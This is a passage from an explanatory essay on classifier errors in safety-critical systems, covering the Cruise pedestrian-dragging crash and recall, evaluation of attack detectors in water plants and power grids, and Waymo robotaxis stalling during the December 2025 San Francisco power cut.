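Koopman objects to excusing the car's reaction time by comparing it with a human's, because the industry advertises computers that react faster than people. He finds that Exponent judges the car inconsistently, as a highly capable machine at one point and as an ordinary driver at another.

The car could also have been going more slowly. While the woman was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary. The prediction was correct, but accelerating left the car less time to respond to anything unexpected.

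By 4.8 seconds before contact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. This omission is closer to a type III error than the mistake about the impact location is. A collision in the next lane can throw people or vehicles into the robotaxi's path, so the software needed to predict that collision too.

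Braking for every pedestrian who pauses in the next lane could cause more collisions from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) concerns unexpected braking when vehicles or cyclists suddenly approached from behind. It covered 1,194 cars and listed eight collisions that might be related, although Cruise disputed NHTSA's conclusions. However, a car can ease off the accelerator for a pedestrian stuck in traffic and reserve hard braking for the much rarer case in which another vehicle has hit someone.

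### A fallback is another decision

A fallback can still be dangerous, though engineers may be tempted to assume otherwise. In San Francisco, the software chose its fallback using the same faulty representation of the surroundings that had contributed to the collision. The circumstances that made the woman hard to track also made it hard for the software to tell where the car had hit her.

Average test results can hide this dependence. In a hypothetical example, a car loses track of the other party in one collision out of 20. It gets the impact location wrong in 0.1% of collisions when tracking works and in 50% when tracking fails. The overall error rate is then 2.6%, and about 96% of the errors occur after tracking has failed. A test that used only clearly visible vehicles and pedestrians would give an error rate of 0.1%.

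When the tracker loses an object, a safer design would abstain by reporting the impact location as unknown and keeping the car still. It could also use evidence that does not depend on the tracker. For example, the anti-lock braking event 1.6 seconds before the robotaxi set off again might have been a warning that a wheel had gone over something.

Koopman classifies such weaknesses as functional insufficiencies, the kind of problem that ISO 21448 covers. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash.

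Zoox, another robotaxi company, later found a related problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a scooter rider who ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco in May 2025 and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider again. Zoox found that at very low speeds its software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. The company paused its driverless operations, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

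### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over when the car should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. According to Cruise, a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain how the new software would have recognised the situation. The update changed only what the car does after an impact, so it did not address Koopman's criticisms of the approach to the crosswalk.

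Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash by then would have been 39% if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and 5% if it were one in 100 million. One event is not enough to determine the rate, but it makes the more optimistic end of the range look doubtful. Even on Cruise's figures, a fleet covering 50 million miles a year would have such a collision between once every two years and five times a year.

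Cruise's handling of the aftermath damaged the company as much as the crash did. The next day, its staff tried to show regulators a full video, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The staff did not tell the DMV or NHTSA about the dragging in those meetings. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless fleet everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

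In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel reported that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Cruise later entered a deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

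Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024, but that December GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the crash. Losing its permits had nevertheless delayed Cruise while competitors kept operating.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. It closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise's driving software was no longer in use on public roads.

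## Attack detectors in water plants and power grids

Water plants and power grids depend on sensor readings that travel over a network. A controller opens a valve when a sensor reports a low water level, so an intruder who falsifies the reading can make the controller flood the tank. Operators use attack detectors to find readings that do not fit the physics of the process. For example, if a tank's inlet is open and its outlet pump is off, the level must rise, so if the reported level stays the same, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the message. Here a type I error is an alarm when nobody has tampered with the plant, and a type II error is an attack that raises no alarm.

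An intruder may study the detector and choose an attack that it will miss. This makes its type II rate much harder to measure than that of a car's pedestrian classifier, because pedestrians do not adapt to the classifier.

Much of the research uses Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a testbed in Singapore. It is a real, room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. Six small industrial computers control it, and six more serve as backups. Recordings of the plant with and without attacks have become a standard benchmark for learned detectors.

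### Predicting the next reading

The detector uses a model of the process to predict each reading from earlier readings and the commands to the pumps and valves. It raises an alarm if the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings, is larger than a threshold.

For a water tank, engineers can take the model from physics. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used this equation for a tank in SWaT, with one step per second:

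next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / base area

If one litre a second flows into a tank with a base of 2 square metres, the level should rise by half a millimetre every second.

Acidity is harder to predict. In SWaT's second stage, a controller starts an acid pump when the pH exceeds 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. The acid takes time to affect the sensor, so the pH swings widely around these values. Urbina and colleagues therefore fitted models to recordings of the plant. A detector built this way learns normal operation and needs no examples of attacks. The tutorial *Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026) describes a more general version, which sorts new data into normal values, rare but possible outliers, and anomalies that should not occur.

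The simplest test looks at one residual at a time. A cumulative test, known as CUSUM, also remembers earlier residuals:

S(next) = max(0, S + |residual| − b)

The allowance b is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so S usually stays near zero. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero. In an invented example, the residual for a water level is normally about 1 millimetre, the simple test has a threshold of 5 millimetres, and the cumulative test uses b = 2 and τ = 20. If every reading is off by 4 millimetres, the simple test never raises an alarm. In the cumulative test, S grows by 2 each second and passes 20 after 11 seconds.

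Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on the acid stage, where a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. In one attack, falsely high pH readings kept the acid pump running, and both tests raised an alarm. In another, the pump kept running after the command to stop while its status signal showed that it had stopped, and only the cumulative test raised an alarm. That test also detected several random attacks, so its detection rate by the usual measure was 100%.

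### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. If the plant is attacked once a year, its operators receive more than 31,000 false alarms for each attack.

The alarms may come in clusters, because a disturbance that the model cannot predict often lasts several seconds. The 86 alarms might then amount to ten or twenty separate episodes, which is still a lot of work for a control room that has probably never had a real attack.

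For a given error rate per decision, the number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector decides. With the same 0.1% rate and one decision a minute, operators would get between one and two false alarms a day. Cumulative tests complicate this further because they can delay a decision until they have more readings. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the average time between false alarms, which is the length of a recording without attacks divided by the number of alarms in it.

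The tutorial suggests letting several detectors vote, to reduce both false alarms and misses. If three detectors each raise false alarms in 0.1% of decisions and their errors are independent, at least two will agree on a false alarm about three times in a million decisions, or about once every four days at one decision per second. But detectors trained on the same recordings tend to make the same errors, so voting helps them much less.

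### The damage an undetected attack can do

The 100% detection rate on SWaT depended on which attacks the researchers tried. They next assumed an attacker who knows the model and the threshold and always keeps the detector's statistic below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition for every detector, so it cannot show which detector is better.

But staying undetected limits what the attacker can do, because the false readings must stay close to what the model predicts. With the simple test in the example above, each reading can be up to 5 millimetres away from its prediction. With the cumulative test, a constant deviation c can continue for n steps without an alarm only if

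c ≤ b + τ/n

The limit is 4 millimetres for ten steps and 2.02 millimetres for a thousand. A detector that misses every such attack can therefore still protect the plant. Urbina and colleagues compare detectors by the average time between false alarms and the largest physical deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time. Lowering the threshold reduces the possible damage but causes more false alarms.

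The researchers applied this measure to a SWaT tank. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports a level of 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker needs a gap of 0.3 metres between the true and the reported level to cause a spill. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. The simple test could prevent a spill only with a very low threshold, which produced many false alarms. With the cumulative test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average was enough to prevent a spill.

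That is eight or nine false alarms a day instead of 86, but the figure is uncertain. The recording without attacks lasted eight hours, so it can have contained only about three false alarms at this threshold. If false alarms occur independently, a count of three is compatible with a true average of about one to 13 hours between false alarms.

The results for acidity are less encouraging. None of the three learned models could indefinitely prevent an undetected attacker from bringing the pH below 5. This took more than five minutes with the best model and less than three with the other two. The comparison covered only thresholds that produced a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, which would mean at least 700 a day. A learned model that predicts the process poorly needs a high threshold to keep false alarms rare, and a high threshold lets an attacker alter the process more without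 being detected.

Urbina and colleagues also analysed network traffic from a large working water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. The cumulative test again did better. Using a closely correlated signal to help predict another restricted the attacker further, if the attacker could falsify only one of the two. An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep every residual near zero, so no threshold helps.

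The harm from a miss also depends on the controller. In a simulated power grid, the researchers let an attacker manipulate the control signal that keeps the frequency at 60 hertz. With a proportional controller, which reacts only to the current deviation, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz without raising an alarm. A proportional-integral controller, which also adds up past deviations, brought the frequency back to 60 hertz even though the attack went undetected. The temporary deviation could still be large, and according to Urbina and colleagues, a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can irreparably damage generators. The proportional-integral controller gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because it used those readings to correct the frequency.

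### When the plant responds to a false alarm

If a detector can intervene in the process as well as monitor it, its false alarms have physical effects. *Cyber–Physical Systems* calls intervention the riskiest phase of such a defence, because an automatic decision can itself cause an accident.

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) measured these effects in a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor normally runs at a pressure of about 2,700 kilopascals (kPa) and could explode above 3,000 kPa. A cumulative test monitors each of three sensors. When a sensor's test raises an alarm, the controller receives the model's predictions instead of that sensor's readings.

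The automatic response worked well against attacks that the detector noticed. In one simulation, an attacker halved the pressure readings. Without the response, the actual pressure reached 3,000 kPa after 23.2 hours. With it, the system switched to the predictions after 10.7 hours and the reactor stayed safe.

To find out what false alarms would do, the researchers simulated 1,000 runs of 40 hours each without any attack. At their chosen thresholds there were no false alarms at all, so they lowered the thresholds to a tenth and repeated the runs:

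| Sensor that the system stopped using | False alarms | Average pressure (kPa) | Highest pressure (kPa) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original thresholds) | 0 | 2,700 | 2,757 |
| Production rate | 61 | 2,710 | 2,779 |
| Pressure | 106 | 2,705 | 2,794 |
| Share of one reactant in the exhaust gas | 53 | 2,706 | 2,776 |

The false alarms raised the highest pressure by 37 kPa and left a margin of 206 kPa below the limit. (The paper's text gives the overall maximum as 2,779 kPa, but its table gives 2,794 kPa.) There were 220 false alarms in 40,000 simulated hours, or one every seven or eight days. Judged by peak pressure, a type I error in the reactor is almost harmless, unlike needless braking on a motorway.

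The reactor is an easy case, as Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge. It reacts slowly and follows the linear model closely, so the controller can manage without a sensor for a while. They intend the response to last only until a person investigates, which they estimate could take a couple of hours. Because the reactor is slow, an attack needed at least ten hours to make it unsafe, so they could also set high thresholds. At those thresholds, attacks designed to escape detection succeeded, but they did not push the pressure past the limit.

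The simulation also left out false alarms caused by equipment faults, which may be the most dangerous kind. Its false alarms came from ordinary fluctuations, during which the model's predictions remained good. If a valve sticks and the pressure really does rise, the sensor's reading departs from the prediction and the detector reports an attack. The system then discards the correct reading and controls the reactor according to the model's wrong prediction. Engineers should test a detector on ordinary equipment faults as well as on normal operation before they allow it to replace readings.

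### Counting one hit as a whole attack

Most studies of learned detectors do not measure pressure or water levels. They compare the detector's output with labels that mark each second of a recording as "attack" or "normal", and often summarise the result in the F1 score. This combines precision with recall, the share of attacked seconds that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

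Many evaluations of attack detectors apply a rule called point adjustment before computing scores. If the detector raises an alarm in at least one second of an attack, the rule counts every second of that attack as detected. This is reasonable because an operator can start to investigate after one alarm. But a detector that raises a single alarm by chance during a ten-minute attack gets credit for detecting all 600 seconds.

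Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks last ten minutes each and make up 12% of a recording. A random detector ignores the readings and raises an alarm in 1% of all seconds. The chance that it hits a given attack at least once is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. A useful detector finds seven attacks out of ten and flags each one from a minute after it starts until it stops. It raises false alarms in 0.01% of normal seconds.

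| | Random detector | Useful detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 without adjustment | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| F1 with adjustment | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| False alarms in a day without attacks | 864 | 9 |

With the adjustment, the random detector gets the highest score. Its false alarms hardly affect the score, because each attack it hits by chance counts as 600 correct seconds, while each false alarm counts as one wrong second. The effect depends on long attacks. If an attack lasted only one minute, the random detector would have a 45% chance of hitting it.

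In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022), Kim and colleagues showed that random scores could look as good as the best published detectors under this rule. One remedy they proposed is to credit the whole attack only if the detector flags more than a certain share of it. If that share were 20%, the random detector in the example would need more than 120 hits in 600 seconds, but it averages six.

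### A high score as a type III error

Engineers can make a type III error by building a detector that scores well on the wrong measure. Suppose their task is to achieve the highest possible adjusted score. A detector with a perfect score would raise no false alarms and would flag every attack at least once, but it could raise its only alarm in the last second of an attack, after the tank had overflowed. By the working test, the engineers would have made a type III error, because a better task was available, such as raising the alarm while there is still time to close the inlet.

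If the task is to flag every second of an attack and the adjusted score is used only to report the results, the late alarm is an ordinary type II error that the score hides. Better scoring is then enough to reveal the problem. If the task itself is wrong, the engineers have to choose a new one and possibly train a new detector.

Similarly, the 100% detection rate on SWaT correctly measures how well the cumulative test detects the attacks that the researchers tried. But an operator needs to know how much damage an attacker who has studied the detector could do, and the same type of model, a linear one, did badly by that measure.

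Second-by-second labels can cause the same problem. An attack that changes a reading for ten minutes without affecting the water counts as 600 attacked seconds, while one that empties a tank in a minute counts as 60. A detector that misses only the short attack would therefore score better than one that misses only the long attack.

### Where evaluation stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still has no common way to count errors. Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, observe that many intrusion detectors are designed mainly to maximize accuracy, precision, recall and F1, without accounting for how errors affect the grid. Urbina and colleagues made a similar complaint about the lack of common measures ten years earlier.

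*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) reports the two errors separately, with a mathematical guarantee for each. The detector compares the latest reading with a weighted average of recent ones and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold r. It requires a model of how the controlled system normally evolves and an upper limit on the noise, but no examples of attacks.

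Both guarantees assume a stable linear system and noise that rarely takes extreme values. The guarantee against false alarms applies when the two preceding readings are genuine, as they always are when nobody is attacking the plant. The probability of a false alarm is then at most δ, a small number the engineer chooses, plus a term that grows with how far the system normally strays from its resting state. The guarantee against misses applies only if the falsification exceeds r by a certain margin. The probability of a miss is then at most 2δ plus a term that depends on the noise and the system.

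The second guarantee therefore does not cover the attackers that Urbina and colleagues studied, who deliberately stay below the threshold. Das and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such attacks for later work.

The theoretical threshold is also extremely high. It contains a constant that is greater than 80 in the proof. For δ = 0.01, r is over 600 times the standard deviation of the noise, even in a system with a single variable. Das and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the threshold on data without attacks. If an engineer lowers it, the guarantee against misses still holds, because a lower threshold can only produce more alarms. But the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds, so the engineer has to rely on the tests.

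Those tests used a simulated pendulum balancing on a cart, not a plant or grid. In three runs, the detector flagged 82% to 86% of the steps under attack and raised false alarms in 1% to 2% of the others. A cumulative test flagged 30% to 48% of the attacked steps, with slightly more false alarms. The detector did better on both measures, but Das and colleagues point out that the cumulative test aims to detect an attack as early as possible. A detector that raises one alarm in the first second and then stays silent would flag few of the attacked steps, although it might be the most useful one to an operator. Point adjustment overvalues that single alarm, counting every step undervalues it, and neither method measures how long the operator has to wait for it.

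The false-alarm rates would also need to be much lower in a real plant. At one decision a second, a rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day. The pendulum's equations imply a hundred steps a second, so a 1% rate there means an average of one false alarm a second.

### Turning errors into costs for generators

Sohag and colleagues try to connect a detector's errors with the running of a power grid. They have submitted the study to the IEEE, an engineering association, for possible publication. The detector uses logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of attack. Each false alarm receives a penalty C_FP and each miss a penalty C_FN. The method assigns every sample in the data to a generator and adds up the penalties for each one. If M₁ is the total for generator 1, M₂ the total for generator 2 and so on, then

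risk cost of generator i = α × Mᵢ / (M₁ + M₂ + …)

The factor α determines how strongly the errors count. The risk cost is added to the generator's operating cost per unit of power, and an optimisation program finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of the generators and lines. Frequent detector errors make a generator more expensive in this calculation, so the program tends to use it less.

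The method then retrains the detector, using the weights from the previous round to rescale the inputs. It repeats this 100 times and keeps the result with the lowest cost. One dataset has 78,377 samples with 128 inputs and two generators. The other, Sherlock, has 43,204 samples with 470 inputs and seven generators. The largest cost reductions compared with the first round were 0.20% on the first dataset, at α = 50,000, and 0.07% on Sherlock, at α = 100. On Sherlock there was no reduction once α reached 1,000.

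These savings are small, and the procedure is biased towards finding them. It takes the lowest cost from the original detector and 100 retrained ones, so the result cannot be worse than the original. The researchers also chose α and both penalties by searching for the values that gave the lowest cost. Elkan's decision rule instead bases the cost of a miss on the damage it does. An engineer who picks the penalty that gives the smallest total learns little about that damage. The total also includes the risk costs, so a 0.20% saving does not mean that fuel spending falls by 0.20%.

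A more basic problem is that the formula divides each generator's penalties by the sum for all generators, so only the shares matter. A detector that makes ten times as many errors of each kind at every generator gets the same risk costs. Extra errors can even reduce the total cost. Suppose α is 100, both kinds of error have the same penalty, and power costs 20 per unit from generator 1 and 30 from generator 2. Demand is 100 units, which either generator could supply alone, and transmission is free.

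| | Original detector | Detector with 30 more errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors at generator 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors at generator 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per unit, generator 1 | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Cost per unit, generator 2 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 30 + 80 = 110 |
| Total cost, all power from generator 1 | 7,000 | 4,000 |

The second detector makes 30 more errors at a generator that supplies no power, and the calculated cost falls by 43%. Engineers who selected detectors by this figure could choose one that misses more attacks. This is a candidate type III error because the optimisation program correctly finds the lowest cost, but that cost does not represent the harm from the detector's errors.

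Dividing by the number of samples instead of the number of penalties would remove this particular fault. More errors would then always raise the risk cost, and a perfect detector would have a risk cost of zero, whereas the published formula divides by zero in that case.

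## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

An attack detector has to label every reading as an attack or as normal, but other classifiers may also abstain and pass the case to a person or a backup. For example, when the software in a Waymo robotaxi is unsure whether to proceed, the car can ask a remote employee and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco, and the cars sent more questions than the staff could handle.

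The power cut began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Some robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

### From dark signals to blocked streets

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first detailed account, explains that the software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The car sometimes also asks a person to confirm that it may go. Waymo introduced this check early on as a precaution, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. In the December power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in "a concentrated spike" and the answers were late.

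Six weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. The figures are company testimony, and the city has no access to the detailed data behind them. The city's own records appear in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). These records are independent of Waymo but incomplete, because staff were handling an emergency and often did not write down what the robotaxis were doing. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) adds a few details from the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained.

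| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a robotaxi that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| about 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| about 5:00 pm | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped robotaxi and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
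| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a robotaxi blocking the way to a fire, and are still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of stopped robotaxis reach their peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the other cases, about 60, somebody had to fetch the car. (SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars.)

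Waymo points out that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. If every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been one stop for every four or five crossings, so the true share was lower. But a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

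The city identified the locations of 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, robotaxis blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. First responders moved robotaxis in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, before the requests surged at about 5 pm. The city's records show a robotaxi in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, but not why it had stopped. Waymo does not explain the timing of the surge. The sun set a few minutes before 5 pm that day, so poor light may have made the junctions harder for the software to handle.

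### When refusing is cheaper than guessing

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* describes the standard way to put a price on abstention, which goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. The 2020 paper sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a refusal at c, a number between 0 and 0.5. A correct decision costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability p_max, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, because that is the chance of being wrong. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

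1 − p_max > c

Under Chow's rule, if a refusal is a twentieth as bad as an error, the classifier should decide only when it is at least 95% sure. With two classes, the better guess is wrong at most half the time, so refusing is never worthwhile if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error.

At a junction the two possible errors have very different costs, as in Elkan's decision rule. Let p be the probability that crossing is unsafe, C_FN the cost of driving into danger, C_FP the cost of staying put needlessly and C_R the cost of a request. If the person who answers is always right, a request is the cheapest choice when

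C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

Suppose, with invented figures, that C_FN is 10,000, C_FP is 10 and C_R is 1. The car should ask whenever p is between 0.01% and 90%. At a junction where p is 0.03%, driving on has an expected cost of 3, compared with 1 for asking. But if the staff are busy and the longer wait raises C_R to 5, driving on becomes the better choice. Once C_R reaches 10, asking is never worthwhile, and the car should cross if p is below about 0.1%.

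Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to a refusal. In a fleet, the harm from a refusal depends on how many other cars are waiting for an answer, which a car cannot detect with its own sensors.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates if the classifier is overconfident. In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020), the classifier instead lists every class that it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate ε, and a person has to step in if the list has more than one entry. With ε set to zero, the list always contains every class, so a person has to step in every time.

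### Classifiers designed to refuse

*Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should not design or evaluate a classifier separately from the system around it. The paper adds several steps to an existing classifier, which may be a black box. One step checks for inputs of an unknown kind. Another calibrates the scores, so that predictions with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Thresholds based on costs then determine which predictions to reject, and a rejection triggers a protective response in the larger system.

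They tested this on tabular data for predicting failures and detecting intrusions and errors. Choosing a classifier by cost, including the cost of rejections, often led to a different choice from the usual measures. Models based on decision trees did better than statistical ones. Combining several grounds for rejection gave a good balance between accuracy, the number of rejections and cost.

In an invented example, the choice between two classifiers depends on the penalty for a refusal. Per 100 inputs, classifier A makes 2 errors and never refuses, while classifier B refuses 10 inputs and makes 0.5 errors on average. Each error carries a penalty of 100. If each refusal carries a penalty of 5, A's total is 200 and B's is 100, so B is better. If the penalty for a refusal is 20, B's total rises to 250 and A is better.

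Sayin and colleagues are right to count refusals against a model, but someone still has to know how much harm a refusal does. They had argued in an earlier paper that this depends on the use and not on the model. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025), a related study by some of the same researchers, concludes that turning errors into rejections is useful because the surrounding system "may easily" handle them, which it could not do in San Francisco.

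### A thousand cars and twenty people

In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The requests add up to 30,000 seconds of work per hour, which keeps about 8 people busy. If the company has 20 people on duty and the requests are independent, fewer than one request in 1,000 has to wait.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs an answer every three minutes. That is 20,000 requests an hour, enough to keep about 167 people busy. The 20 people on duty can answer only 40 requests a minute. Each car drives for two and a half minutes after an answer before it has to ask again, so on average only 40 × 2.5 = 100 cars are moving. The other 900 are standing still. More staff would help as follows:

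| Staff on duty | Time standing per request | Cars standing at any moment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 22.5 minutes | 900 |
| 50 | 7.5 minutes | 750 |
| 100 | 2.5 minutes | 500 |
| 167 | 0.5 minutes | 167 |

(The last row assumes evenly spaced requests. With random ones, the cars would wait somewhat longer.)

A single car that stops at a junction for 30 seconds while it waits for help disrupts hardly anyone. When the whole fleet needs help at once, a car that makes the same request blocks the street for more than 20 minutes. Most of the fleet would stop within about five minutes, far too quickly for the operator to call in extra staff.

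The cars run the same software, so a scene that causes uncertainty in one will probably do so in the next. During the power cut, this uncertainty repeated from car to car, much as one camera's errors can repeat from frame to frame, as on the taxiway. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will not notice the problem, because on those days the cars run into trouble at different times.

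Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a post from February, reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. If all 70 had been available to San Francisco and each answer had taken 30 seconds, they could have given 8,400 answers an hour, more than one for each of the 7,000 or so crossings that day. The backlog suggests that answers took much longer, that far fewer people were available, or that cars often sent repeat requests. The staff also cover other cities, and the number on duty in December may have been different.

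The other backups failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day at the time. According to SFCTA, Waymo also attributed the hotline's slow answers to the surge in requests. SFMTA describes an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

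Answering the questions in order may not be enough either. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each car separately. A staff member could correctly tell a car that the junction is safe, but the car would still be unable to move if the one in front was stuck.

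Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That seems fair, but the software's request rule also contributed, because it created work that the operation could not manage.

### Whether a request is a false alarm

A robotaxi that requests help is reporting neither a hazard nor a clear road, so the request is not strictly a type I error. Recording such requests in a confusion matrix requires a third column.

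However, the car stands still while it waits for an answer, just as it would after an alarm. If the junction is safe to cross and nobody answers for ten minutes, the request has the same physical effect as a ten-minute false alarm. If the answer comes after five seconds, the request adds little to the delay from the four-way stop. Whether a refusal is as bad as a false alarm therefore depends on how quickly staff respond as well as on the classifier.

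Many of the requests were probably needless, since most of the long stops ended with the car driving on. But a junction that is clear after ten minutes may not have been clear when the car first sent its request, so Waymo's figures are not enough to work out the share of needless requests.

Under the working test for type III errors, the classifier's uncertainty was part of the cause, because a perfect classifier would have determined when to cross without requesting help. The rule for sending requests had a separate fault. As Waymo describes it, a car whose classifier was uncertain sent a request and waited, however many others were already waiting. Even if each car had followed Chow's rule perfectly, using the penalty for a request on an ordinary day, the fleet would still have blocked the streets. This was a type III error, because the rule solved the problem for a single car when Waymo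 needed a rule for hundreds.

### What driving on would have risked

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars' performance and argued that they could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them drive without the extra check. Mass Transit quotes him as saying that people will at some point have to "trust in robotics" in emergencies.

The 7,000 crossings, which Waymo describes as successful, give his argument some support. If none of them ended in a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 1 in 2,300. But the cars made the most doubtful crossings only after a person had checked the scene, so this figure does not show how dangerous those crossings would have been without the check. At a dark junction another driver may fail to stop, and pedestrians are hard to see when the street lamps are out too. Police officers were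 also directing traffic at some junctions, where a car that follows the four-way-stop rule may do the wrong thing.

Suppose that 1,500 crossings were doubtful. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision without the check, driving on would have caused 0.15 collisions on average, which many people would accept to keep ambulances moving. If the chance was 1 in 100, the average would have been 15. Both probabilities are invented, and Waymo has not published an estimate that would show which is closer to the truth.

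Besides crossing the junction or blocking the lane, a car can pull over before it reaches the junction, and the company can take cars off the road before the queue grows. Waymo eventually did both, but suspended the service almost an hour after the requests surged. The city received most of its reports in the two hours after the suspension, presumably because cars on their way to a depot had to pass the same dark junctions. A suspension has to come early to be of much use. The loss of power at Waymo's own facilities at about 3 pm would have been a good reason for one, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

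### Waymo's changes and the regulators

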